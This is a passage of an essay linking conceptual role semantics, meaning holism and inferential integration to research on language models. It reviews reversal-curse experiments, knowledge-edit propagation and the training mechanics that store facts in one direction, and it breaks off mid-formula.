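# Reversal failures and unpropagated knowledge edits as evidence about inferential integration in language models

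## Inferential roles, holism and integration

Large language models store many facts, but some of those facts are disconnected from one another. OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Researchers have also edited models to change their answer about a person's country of citizenship. The edited model names the new country, but when asked who the head of state of that person's country is, it often names the head of state of the old one.

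If a person did this, we might wonder whether they understood the word "mother" or "citizen" at all. Some philosophers would take that doubt seriously, because they think understanding a word is largely a matter of being ready to draw the right inferences with it. On this view, the two failures could be evidence that a model's words have patchy meanings, or meanings different from ours. They could also be evidence of a separate, less dramatic problem, which is that information inside a model does not reach all the places where it would be useful.

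### Meaning as inferential role

*Role semantics*, which most philosophers call conceptual role semantics, is the family of theories on which an expression's meaning is, or depends on, its *inferential role*, the pattern of inferences it takes part in, as premise and as conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, these theories share the idea that an item's meaning comes from its use, not from what it consists of or what accompanies it.

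Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gave an account of inferential role that recurs in writing about language models. For Block, the role of an expression is its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, that is, how it combines with other expressions to get a thinker from sensory input to behaviour. He compares this to the culinary role of herring, which is what remains of their effects in the world once we ignore those that have no bearing on human dining. Similarly, a word's inferential role is what remains once we ignore all its effects except those involved in inference, decision and the like.

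Block's example is an arrow, a symbol in the head that means "if … then". Suppose a thinker has stored the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". If the arrow has the right role, adding "Felix is a cat" makes the thinker tend to write down "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" makes the thinker tend to write down "Felix is not a cat". The question "Is Felix an animal?" prompts a search for "Felix is a cat". The arrow's role therefore covers both what to conclude from a premise and which premises to look for when given a question.

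A word's role is its contribution to the roles of sentences. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, represents it simply as an ordered pair ⟨X, Y⟩. X is the set of all inferences that end in a sentence containing the word, and Y is the set of all inferences that start from one. For "mother", X includes the inferences to "Ann is Ben's mother" from "Ann gave birth to Ben" (surrogacy aside) and from "Ben is Ann's son" together with "Ann is a woman". Y includes the inferences from "Ann is Ben's mother" to "Ann is a woman", "Ben is Ann's child" and "Ann is older than Ben". If we add the premise that Ben is Carla's father, it follows that Ann is Carla's grandmother. Other inferences are looser, such as that Ann probably knows when Ben's birthday is.

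Philosophers disagree about whose inferences these are and whether inferential roles extend to things in the world. Wilfrid Sellars, one of the founders of the view, explained meaning by the rule-governed moves and transitions that an expression takes part in, though Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never made clear what sort of thing these are. Gilbert Harman, in a passage that appears in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, makes the content of a concept depend on its role in perception, inference and the practical reasoning that leads to action, and counts relations to things in the world as part of that role. Block limits the role to what happens inside the head and adds a second, external factor that ties words to things, because two people could reason identically with the word "water" in places where different liquids fill the rivers.

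Robert Brandom's version, *inferentialism*, is normative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), it bases a word's role on the inferences that speakers should make, or that their community endorses, which can differ from the ones an individual makes. If a speaker never infers "Ben is Ann's child" from "Ann is Ben's mother", then on Block's account something is missing from that speaker's role for "mother", while on Brandom's the role is intact and the speaker has made a mistake with the word.

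### From roles to holism

Block uses the word "tiger" to illustrate the difficulty of saying how much of a word's inferential role fixes its meaning. Suppose you are prepared to infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and someone else is not. Do the two of you mean different things by "tiger"? What if you disagree about the inference from "tiger" to "animal"? Anyone who holds that only the disagreement about "animal" affects the meaning must explain how the two inferences differ.

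Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out where the lack of such an account is supposed to lead:

1. An expression's inferential relations at least partly constitute its meaning.
2. No principled distinction separates the inferential relations that constitute its meaning from those that do not.
3. So all of an expression's inferential relations constitute its meaning.

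The conclusion is *meaning holism*. Its rivals are atomism, the view that a word's meaning depends on no other word's, and molecularism, the view that it depends on the meanings of a few others. In an example from Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, a molecularist might hold that "chase" means "try to catch" and that its meaning depends on no other words.

Support for premise 2 comes largely from W. V. Quine's 1951 attack on the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by virtue of meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. If Quine was right, the role theorist has no special class of definitional inferences to rely on. Block thinks such a class would not help much anyway, because "cat" reduced to its definitional inferences, without ones like "can probably purr", looks just like "dog" reduced in the same way.

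Fodor and Lepore do not accept the argument. They point out that it is a slippery slope argument. There is no principled point at which a hill becomes a mountain, but it does not follow that every hill is a mountain. Their main complaint concerns compositionality, the principle that the meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and how they combine. Suppose you think that brown cows in particular are dangerous. You then infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or "cow" alone. So whole inferential roles do not compose the way meanings do; only the analytic part of a role does. If there is an analytic part, premise 2 is false, and if there is none, premise 1 is false. The argument for holism fails either way, though in the second case role semantics fails too.

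The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Block with a holist reply to the objection that inferential roles do not compose, and illustrates it with "pet fish". People infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, though nothing in "pet" or "fish" alone seems to license this. The holist can add "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish" to the role of "pet", and then the roles compose. This seems ad hoc, but anyone who objects that the inference does not belong in the role of "pet" already assumes that some inferences do not count toward meaning, and so assumes that holism is false.

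The argument is better read as a challenge than as a proof. Role theorists can escape it if they can distinguish what fixes a word's meaning from what doesn't, and several have tried. Block lists Christopher Peacocke, who counts the inferences that thinkers find primitively compelling, and Paul Horwich, who counts the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Theorists who cannot make the distinction are pushed towards holism. If every belief involving a word helps to fix its meaning, then learning that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo seems to change what "elephant" means. Block would accept this and replace strict sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that holists need not accept it, because holism is separable from the thesis that meanings are unstable. An election result, for example,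 depends on all the votes but usually stays the same when one of them changes.

### Inferential integration

Holism concerns what fixes meaning, whereas Stephen Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, tried to say what separates beliefs from the many other mental states that carry information and help to produce beliefs. He calls these other states subdoxastic. For example, ordinary speakers can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one without being able to state the rules. Stich supposes, for the sake of argument, that the rules are nonetheless present in some form, in states that the speakers cannot report, but hardly anyone would call those states beliefs.

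Subdoxastic states don't count as beliefs, partly because we have no conscious access to them and partly because they lack *inferential integration*. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Subdoxastic states lead to only a narrow range of beliefs, and only a narrow range of beliefs, if any, leads to them.

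Suppose a linguist believes some rule of grammar, r, while another speaker's language faculty merely uses it. Both come to believe that if r is a rule of the language, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the speaker will not, despite relying on r constantly. Stich takes another example from an experiment by E. H. Hess, who showed men two nearly identical photographs of the same face, one with the pupils enlarged. The men found the face with enlarged pupils more attractive but could not say why, although something in them had registered the pupils. A man who also believed that the earlobes were enlarged would be unlikely to conclude that several features were, because he could not combine that belief with the information about the pupils.

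Stich does not suppose that anyone draws every inference logic permits, so integration comes in degrees. Even ordinary beliefs can fail to be integrated. In *Precis of Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind*, Marcus describes a parent who finds money missing and infers that a son is stealing again. If the parent instead represses the hypothesis because it is too painful to entertain, the relevant beliefs stay fragmented and the parent never draws the inference.

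In any system, then, inferential integration is the degree to which a piece of information is available as a premise alongside everything else the system holds, so that a change in it spreads to what follows from it. The part about change goes somewhat beyond Stich, who writes about drawing conclusions and says little about withdrawing them. The two can differ. For example, someone who worked out years ago that Ann is Carla's grandmother, and has forgotten how, may go on believing it after learning that Ben is not Carla's father. This can happen even if the premise about Ben is well integrated, because the person holds the old conclusion as a separate item.

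### Why holism and integration come apart

Holism and integration are easy to confuse because both involve something that spreads through a network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines meaning holism as the view that a change in the meaning of any one term produces a change in the meanings of all the rest. This does not imply that new information will work its way through a mind. A man whose sister gives birth on another continent becomes an uncle at once, because of what it is to be an uncle, whether or not the news reaches him. Holism concerns changes like his becoming an uncle, while integration concerns whether the news arrives.

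Holism and integration can each hold without the other. A club secretary might keep two card files, one ordered by members' names and giving each member's town, the other ordered by town and listing the members who live there. A holist can count every card in both files as part of the role of a member's name. If a member moves and the secretary corrects only the card under the member's name, the other file still lists her under the old town. All the links count towards the role, but they change one at a time. For the holist, the role of the member's name has changed and now contains a contradiction.

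The opposite combination is just as coherent. Fodor has defended atomist theories, on which "dog" means dog because of some causal or informational connection between dogs and the word, whatever else the speaker believes. A speaker whose words get their meaning this way can still have beliefs about dogs that are inferentially promiscuous in Stich's sense. If they are told that the neighbours' dog has died, they will stop expecting it to bark and stop saving bones for it.

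Holism and integration are somewhat related, however. Block's roles include the effects a thought would have in circumstances that have not arisen, so poor integration removes links from a role. A fact that cannot serve as a premise lacks connections that the same fact has in a better organised mind. Integration therefore helps determine which role an expression has, while holism is a claim about how much of that role matters to meaning. A role is *fragmentary* if one part of it can be present, or change, without the others. A holist who ties meaning to an individual's own inferences, and accepts that any difference in role makes a difference in meaning, must hold that words with fragmentary roles differ in meaning, at least slightly, from the same words used by a speaker whose inferences are integrated. A molecularist may find that the same fragmentary role contains every link that matters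 to meaning.

### Facts in a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, a web of simple units in which each connection carries a number, its *weight*. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how training sets these numbers. The network receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for each possible next token:

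P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", for example, a good model puts a high probability on "be". In *next-token training*, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error in such predictions, using a body of text that may run to trillions of words. Each prediction depends only on the preceding text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of texts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and experimenters use it to teach a model a new fact, often an invented one, and test what the model can do with it.

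A fact can be available to a model *in the weights*, because training put it there, or *in the prompt*, the text a user supplies with the question. Putting a fact in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. This is roughly the difference between remembering a telephone number and reading it off a card. A model may draw an inference when the premise is in the prompt but fail to draw it when the same premise is in the weights, so any claim about what a model can infer must include where the premise was.

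Researchers usually write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). The same fact in the other order is (Mary Lee Pfeiffer, son, Tom Cruise). A model shows the *reversal curse* when it is trained on a fact in one order and fails to retrieve it in the other. *Knowledge editing* changes a model, usually its weights, so that it gives a new answer about one fact, replacing (s, r, o) with (s, r, o*). The edit's *ripple effect* is the set of further facts that should change as a result. Experimenters often test for it with a *two-hop question*, which requires chaining two facts. For example, naming the head of state of Ann's country requires knowing that Ann is a citizen of Norway and who Norway's head of state is. Norway, which the question does not mention, is the *bridge entity*.

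Although none of this obviously calls for a theory of meaning, people bring one in because a model that learns from text alone never encounters the things that words stand for. If meaning is reference, such a model would have trouble learning what words mean. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that reference does not determine most meanings. We can imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. They would all be stamps because of their connections with letters, payment and delivery. Text carries traces of such connections because people who had the concepts wrote it, and a model might recover the connections from those traces. Millière and Buckner are more cautious and think it remains unclear whether the correlations that models learn amount to inferential roles or only simulate them.

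Piantadosi and Hill also maintain that nobody can determine which meanings a model has by inspecting its architecture or training data. One has to find out how its internal states relate to each other. This requires tests, and their postage stamp example suggests which ones. They write that when credit cards were introduced, the meaning of "postage stamp" changed too, and we knew right away that we could buy stamps with a card. The first claim is about holism and the second is about integration. The second may well be true of people and false of a language model.

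Holism alone gives no reason to expect a model to pass or fail tests of reversal or edit propagation. Suppose a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but cannot name her son when given her name. If meaning depends on every inferential link, the missing link makes some difference to what the two names mean in that model, but holism would be just as true if the link were present. Likewise, an edit that changes one answer about a name changes that name's inferential role, even if no other answer changes.

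Integration does yield predictions. If a fact about a mother and her son is well integrated, and the model also has the ordinary link between "mother" and "son", it should answer in either direction, whichever order the training text used. Editing a person's citizenship should also change the model's answer about that person's head of state. If facts are poorly integrated, success should depend on the order and wording of the training text, and an edit should change the answers to questions much like the one it targeted but not to questions about more distant consequences. Reversal is the more basic test because it requires almost no knowledge beyond the fact itself, whereas a two-hop question requires another fact, which the model may lack. A reversal failure would therefore be hard to explain away, provided the experimenters can show that the model had the fact.

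## Experiments on reversing a learned fact

### What counts as a valid reversal

The usual summary of the reversal curse, that a model learns "A is B" without "B is A", is imprecise because the second statement does not always follow from the first. If Ann is a surgeon, it does not follow that the surgeon is Ann. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful definition. If the training text states that A stands in relation R to B, a model can reverse this fact if it produces A when given B and the inverse relation, R⁻¹. The inverse of "is the mother of" is "is a child of", and the inverse of "comes before" is "comes after". A model that answers the swapped question with A when the fact doesn't support that question makes a different mistake, over-reversal.

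Some facts are easier to test fairly in reverse than others. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" states an identity, which holds in both directions, because the description fits exactly one person. Kinship facts can also be reversed, but the reversed question may have more than one correct answer. If we teach a model that Ann is Ben's mother and then ask it to name a child of Ann's, it could correctly name Ben's sister.

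An experimenter also has to confirm that the model can retrieve the fact in the trained order and that the training text never states it in the reverse order. For a fact about a real celebrity, checking the second condition would mean searching trillions of words that the developer often keeps private, so most experimenters use invented facts.

### Fine-tuning on invented facts

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. They used GPT-4 to write names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, then paired them at random. In one set of 30 facts, the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. A further set of facts appeared in both orders, in separate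 documents, so that the models could learn that such facts can be reversed.

They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on the whole collection and tested it with wordings not in the training text. These are the scores of the largest version, which has 175 billion weights. The last column comes from a separate control without fine-tuning on the facts.

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse order, fact in the prompt |
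|---|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Each row makes up for a weakness in the other. With description-first facts, the model nearly always named the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, so it had clearly learned the fact. But the answer to the reversed question is a long description, which is hard to reproduce exactly, as the scoring required. With name-first facts, the evidence that the model had learned the fact is weaker, partly because the description is then the answer to the forward question. But the reversed answer is just a name, and the model still never produced it.

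Training might make the correct name more likely without making it the most likely, so a model could score zero even if training had some effect in the reverse direction. Berglund and colleagues tested this for the name-first facts by giving the model a description and comparing the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. With only 30 names per run, the test could have missed a small effect, but it found no sign of a weak association that a better question might reveal.

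The researchers also varied the training settings, repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama-1 model, enlarged the collection to 40,000 documents and tried another method of fine-tuning. None of these changes raised reverse accuracy above what guessing among the trained names would give.

The control in the last column puts the fact in the prompt instead of the weights. For example, the prompt contains the statement that Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, followed by a question about who the director of that film is. It also contains three worked examples of such reversals. Across four model sizes and both orders, GPT-3 scored 100% in every case but one, where the smallest model scored 96.67%. So GPT-3 can reverse a statement in its prompt, and a general inability to infer "the composer is X" from "X is the composer" does not explain its failures when the fact is in the weights.

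The control is easier in one respect, because the prompt contains the answer and the model only has to copy it, but some models still fail. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested models with prompts that stated a father–son relation and had them complete a sentence about it in the inverse direction. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, while the larger Mistral-7B mostly overcame the problem. Berglund and colleagues' worked examples may have helped the smaller versions of GPT-3.

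In another experiment, which used no names or descriptions, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on instructions of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*" or "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". One question asked about a favourite childhood book, with the answer *Charlotte's Web*. Both forms ask for the same behaviour. Each training set had 1,100 instructions, and for 1,000 of them the models also saw the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100 questions, models trained on the question-first instructions answered more than 80% correctly. Models trained on the answer-first instructions got less than 7%, which Berglund and colleagues attribute to chance, since many of the trained answers were on related topics. This result is hard to explain by the difficulty of inverting a relation, because the models only had to follow the instruction.

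### Celebrities and their parents

The Tom Cruise example comes from a test of facts that models had learned in ordinary training. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child–parent pairs. When they then gave it each parent's name and asked it to name a child, it succeeded 33% of the time.

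The two percentages cover different sets of pairs. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the other direction, so on those pairs the fall is from 100% to 33%. But the scoring was generous. Berglund and colleagues asked each question ten times, partly because a parent may have other children, and counted a single correct answer as a success.

They call the conclusions from this experiment tentative. They did not know what was in GPT-4's training text, and they suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could make it decline to answer. To address the second worry, they also tested Llama-1 models without such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The first worry remains. Web pages mention Tom Cruise's mother mostly when discussing him, so the sentence that starts with her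 name is rare, but the training text may still include it.

These scores are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old. The example has also become well known, so a newer model's training data may well include many statements that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. A correct answer from such a model would be little evidence that it can reverse a fact.

### Evidence from training itself

Fine-tuning adds a handful of facts to a model that has already learned a great deal, and perhaps facts that arrive this way are unusually isolated. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. A biography gave a person's name and then six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. Allen-Zhu and Li then asked for the name, given some or all of the attributes. For instance,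 who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park? (Anya Briar Forger.)

They also trained the models on questions of this kind, with answers, for half of the people, and tested them on the other half. The models had 50,000 people from whom to learn the task, but their accuracy on the other half was still near zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Accuracy did not improve with larger models, with up to 5 million people, or with five differently worded biographies per person that had shuffled sentences and the full name in every sentence. It improved only when the training text placed some attributes before the name, in which case the question was no longer a reversal.

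Models trained on varied biographies retrieved attributes in the forward direction with over 96% accuracy on average. They had stored the facts and seen many examples of the task, so their failure in the reverse direction is difficult to explain as an artifact of fine-tuning or a misunderstanding of the question.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on sentences from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given one sentence, it produced the next 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. GPT-4 did better with the Bible, where it could work out the number of the preceding verse and then recall the verse with that number. This method depends on the verse numbers as an index, and every step runs forwards because Bible texts print the numbers both before and after the verses.

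Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reached a similar result without training new models. An influence function estimates how much an extra training text would change the probability of a given answer. The team noticed that the texts with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they invented a first President of the Republic of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of various sentences about him on the completion of a prompt that gave the office but not the name.

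Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, though not to zero. Grosse and colleagues then deleted the mention of the office from the name-first sentence, and the remaining influence hardly changed. That remainder seems to have come from the presence of the string "Zorald Pfaff", which makes the string a little more likely in any context, rather than from anything about Astrobia.

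Grosse and colleagues found the same pattern in translation. One text that gave English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin prompt. Flipping the order of the languages reduced this to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. These measurements, from models with up to 52 billion weights, concern what models learn from ordinary training text, which Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuning could not show. But influence functions describe only small changes around a model's final weights, and Grosse and colleagues accept that a model might still learn to generalise across word orders through some process during training that the method does not capture.

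### When the question contains both terms

All these tests require the model to produce the missing term without seeing any answer options. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model learns to predict what people would write, so it could in principle have inferred "B is A" without writing it when prompted. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore compared open questions with multiple-choice questions, using six chat models they had fine-tuned on Berglund and colleagues' name-first and description-first facts. In the multiple-choice questions, the models had to pick the right name for a description, or the right description for a name, from four options.

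The table shows the range of scores across the six models. The scores for open questions measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the response. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

| Order in the training text | Open question, same order | Open question, reverse order | Multiple choice, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 91.5–97.4% | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
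| Description, then name | 84.6–94.2% | 4.9–11.1% | 22.3–31.4% |

The results on open questions reproduce the reversal curse. On multiple-choice questions, models trained on name-first facts could usually match names and descriptions in either direction. Models trained on description-first facts scored little better than chance, even on questions they could answer without options. For example, a model could name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* unaided but fail to pick the same name from a list of four.

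Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "thinking bias" towards names. They asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, and the fact had a person's name as its subject in 70.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In one example, a Llama-2 model had learned that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was called Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose Pendleton. Starting from names works if training linked names to descriptions, but not if it only linked descriptions to names. Unmodified chat models also started from names in over 90% of cases when asked about real celebrities.

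Lin and colleagues conclude that models grasp the equivalence of name and description, and that the reversal curse is a failure of backward recall. The first claim goes further than the evidence. A model with only a one-way link from each name to its description could do well on the name-first questions by checking which of the four names leads to the description in the question. Lin and colleagues consider a simpler explanation, that models just pick the pair of terms that occurred together in training. They point out that the terms also occurred together in the description-first facts, where the models fail. This is good evidence against the simpler explanation, but it does not rule out a one-way link.

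Still, the experiment shows that the model can use a fact learned in one order to answer a reversed question, if the prompt supplies the term that came first when the model learned the fact.

### Word order and the inverse relation

A reversed question often changes both the order of the names and the word for the relation. Suppose a model has read that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. To answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", it has to start from the name that came second and connect "son" with "mother". If it fails, the problem could be in either step. The difference matters for a theory of meaning because a model without the connection between "son" and "mother" would lack a central part of the inferential role of "mother".

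Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented people. For some families the text gave each relation in both directions, so the models could learn how "father" and "son" are related. For others it gave only one, such as "A is the father of B". Zhu and colleagues then asked about this second group. "Who is the son of A?" uses the inverse relation but keeps the order of the names, while "Who is the father of B?" repeats the original relation and reverses the order. (In their invented world every father's child is a son, which makes the inverse valid.)

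Under favourable training conditions, the models answered questions like "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy, but they did far worse when the question reversed the order of the names. The gap was about the same for symmetric relations like "friend", which are their own inverses. The gap nearly disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders.

At least in these models, the obstacle is the order of the terms, not a failure to learn the inverse relation. A model can learn the link from "father" to "son", and apply it to a fact it has read in only one form, yet still be unable to get from B back to A. The models were small, the text came from a few templates and the relations were simple, so the result may not extend to large models. But it is consistent with the instruction experiment, which changed the order but kept the meaning.

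### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models also fail the fine-tuning test. Jeon and colleagues trained three next-token models on facts in one order and tested them in both orders. The facts paired parents with children and people with descriptions, or came from the T-REx dataset. The newest model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 with 4 billion weights, scored between 81% and 100% in the trained order and between 0% and 3% in reverse. Qwen-2.5 did about as badly in reverse, and Llama-3.1 did slightly better; its best reverse score was 15.9%, on one of the parent–child tasks. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), a small Llama-3.2 model learned 100 randomly paired husbands and wives, and 100 parents and children, in one order. Its reverse accuracy stayed at zero until the experimenters changed the training data.

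Jeon and colleagues included Qwen-3.5, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, to see whether that would help. Their test was narrow, though, because they limited answers to 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room for a model to list candidate names and check each against what it remembers. Lin and colleagues' models could have solved the multiple-choice questions this way. Writing out candidates could sometimes make up for the lack of a backward link in the weights, though it would not create one.

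All these models are also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The results show that several years of changes to models and training have not removed the effect when a fact appears in only one order. We can't infer from them how often a leading system will fail on a real question, because that depends on how often its training text stated the fact in both orders.

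## Why next-token training stores a fact in one direction

### The loss on a single sentence

Next-token training works by reducing a number called the *loss*: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If we treat "A is B" as just two tokens, A and then B, the loss is

loss = −log p(A) − log p(B given A)

Reducing the first term makes A more likely at the start of a text, and reducing the second makes B more likely after A. The loss does not include the probability of A given B, so training can reduce the loss as far as possible without raising that probability.

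Bayes' rule relates the two directions: p(A given B) = p(B given A) × p(A) / p(B). Suppose a director (A) and her only film (B) each appear in one document in a thousand, and always in the same ones. Then p(B given A) is 1, p(A) and p(B) are both 0.001, and p(A given B) must be 1. But a language model estimates p(A given B) by running the network on B, not by combining the other three numbers, so its estimate may not agree with Bayes' rule.

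Berglund and colleagues suggest that training a model on "A is B" may change its representation of A to include information about B. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also be useful, in case someone later asks about B. But they call the gradient, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, "myopic" because it depends on how well the model predicted B from A, not on any future need to predict A from B.

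If this is right, changing the loss should change the result, even in the same model. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this with two GLM models, which can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in blanked-out stretches of text using the words on both sides. After next-token training on name-first facts, both models scored 0% in reverse. After fill-in-the-blank training, they scored 88% and 74%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in blanks but never blanked out A, and reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test. So training has to make the model predict A at some point, and seeing the words on both sides of a blank isn't enough.

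### One fact in a small matrix

A small example shows what happens to the weights. Networks represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and multiply them by matrices of weights. Let A be the vector a = (1, 0) and B the vector b = (0, 1). These are perpendicular and have length 1, so a·a = 1, b·b = 1 and a·b = 0. We can store the fact "A is B" as the matrix

M = b aᵀ

which has (0, 0) as its first row and (1, 0) as its second. The score of an answer y given an input x is yᵀMx. So:

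- Score of B given A: bᵀ(b aᵀ)a = (b·b)(a·a) = 1
- Score of A given B: aᵀ(b aᵀ)b = (a·b)(a·b) = 0

Answering in reverse requires adding a second term, a bᵀ, to the matrix. The sum b aᵀ + a bᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). It is symmetric (swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged) and gives a score of 1 in both directions.

Why doesn't training find the symmetric matrix? Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens with four perpendicular vectors, and M starts at zero, so that every token has a probability of 25% after any input. One training step on "A, then B" changes the matrix by

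ΔM = η (b − p) aᵀ

where η is the step size and p is the average of the four vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them after A. With a step size of 1, the score of B after A rises by 0.75 and the other three scores fall by 0.25. This takes p(B given A) from 25% to about 48%. But the whole change is multiplied by aᵀ, and aᵀb = 0, so it does nothing when the input is B. However often we repeat the step, p(A given B) stays at exactly 25%.

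Real word vectors are only roughly perpendicular, but this makes little difference. If a·b were 0.1, storing b aᵀ would give the reverse direction a score of 0.01, compared with 1 for the forward direction.

A matrix can store many facts as a sum of terms, each linking an input to an output. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a layer in which the term linking input v to output u is weighted by the log probability that u follows v. That weight does not depend on how often v follows u.

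If we forced the matrix to be symmetric, the model would also reverse one-way facts, inferring from "Alice likes Bob" that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, tested chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C. A model that treats every link as symmetric cannot tell whether A or C comes after B. When they trained a model on extra text that swapped the entities without marking the swap, it answered only about half the questions correctly, and 44% of the time it named the entity on the wrong side.

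### Facts as keys and values

Large models contain many matrices, but some of them seem to work rather like M. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward layers process the vector at each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write a feed-forward layer as

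FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the incoming vector. Each row of K is a *key*, and multiplying it by x measures how well the two match. The function f typically turns negative matches into zeros. Each row of V is a *value*, and the output is the sum of the values, weighted by how well their keys matched. In these terms, M is a store with a single entry, with key A and value B. The reversed fact would be another entry, with key B and value A, and nothing in the formula links the two entries.

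Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that best matched each one. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key responded to fragments that break off in the middle of a time range. In the upper layers, a value's top choice was the token that followed its key's best-matching fragment only up to about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input also activates hundreds of entries per layer. The experiment therefore supports the claim that storage runs from earlier text to the next token better than it supports the claim that each fact has its own entry.

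The evidence from individual facts is more direct. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed facts by writing new entries into a feed-forward layer, with the subject's name as the key. They report that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse are stored separately, so changing both takes two edits. Recall also seems to start from the subject. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that replaced the vectors at the subject's name with versions from earlier layers, before the network had added much information about the subject. This reduced the rate at which the model extracted the right attribute by up to 50%.

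### A proof for simplified models

The matrix example has only one fact. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a similar result for models that train on many facts, most of them in both orders. (This is a different team from the Zhu and Liu who separated word order from the inverse relation.)

Their first model is essentially the matrix above with a larger vocabulary and fixed random vectors. Its training set consists of pairs such as authors and books. For every pair but one, the model sees both "author, book" and "book, author". For the remaining pair it sees only "author, book", and the test is whether it can produce the author from the book. If L is the training loss and L_rev is the loss on the test, then with high probability, at every time t during training,

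L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

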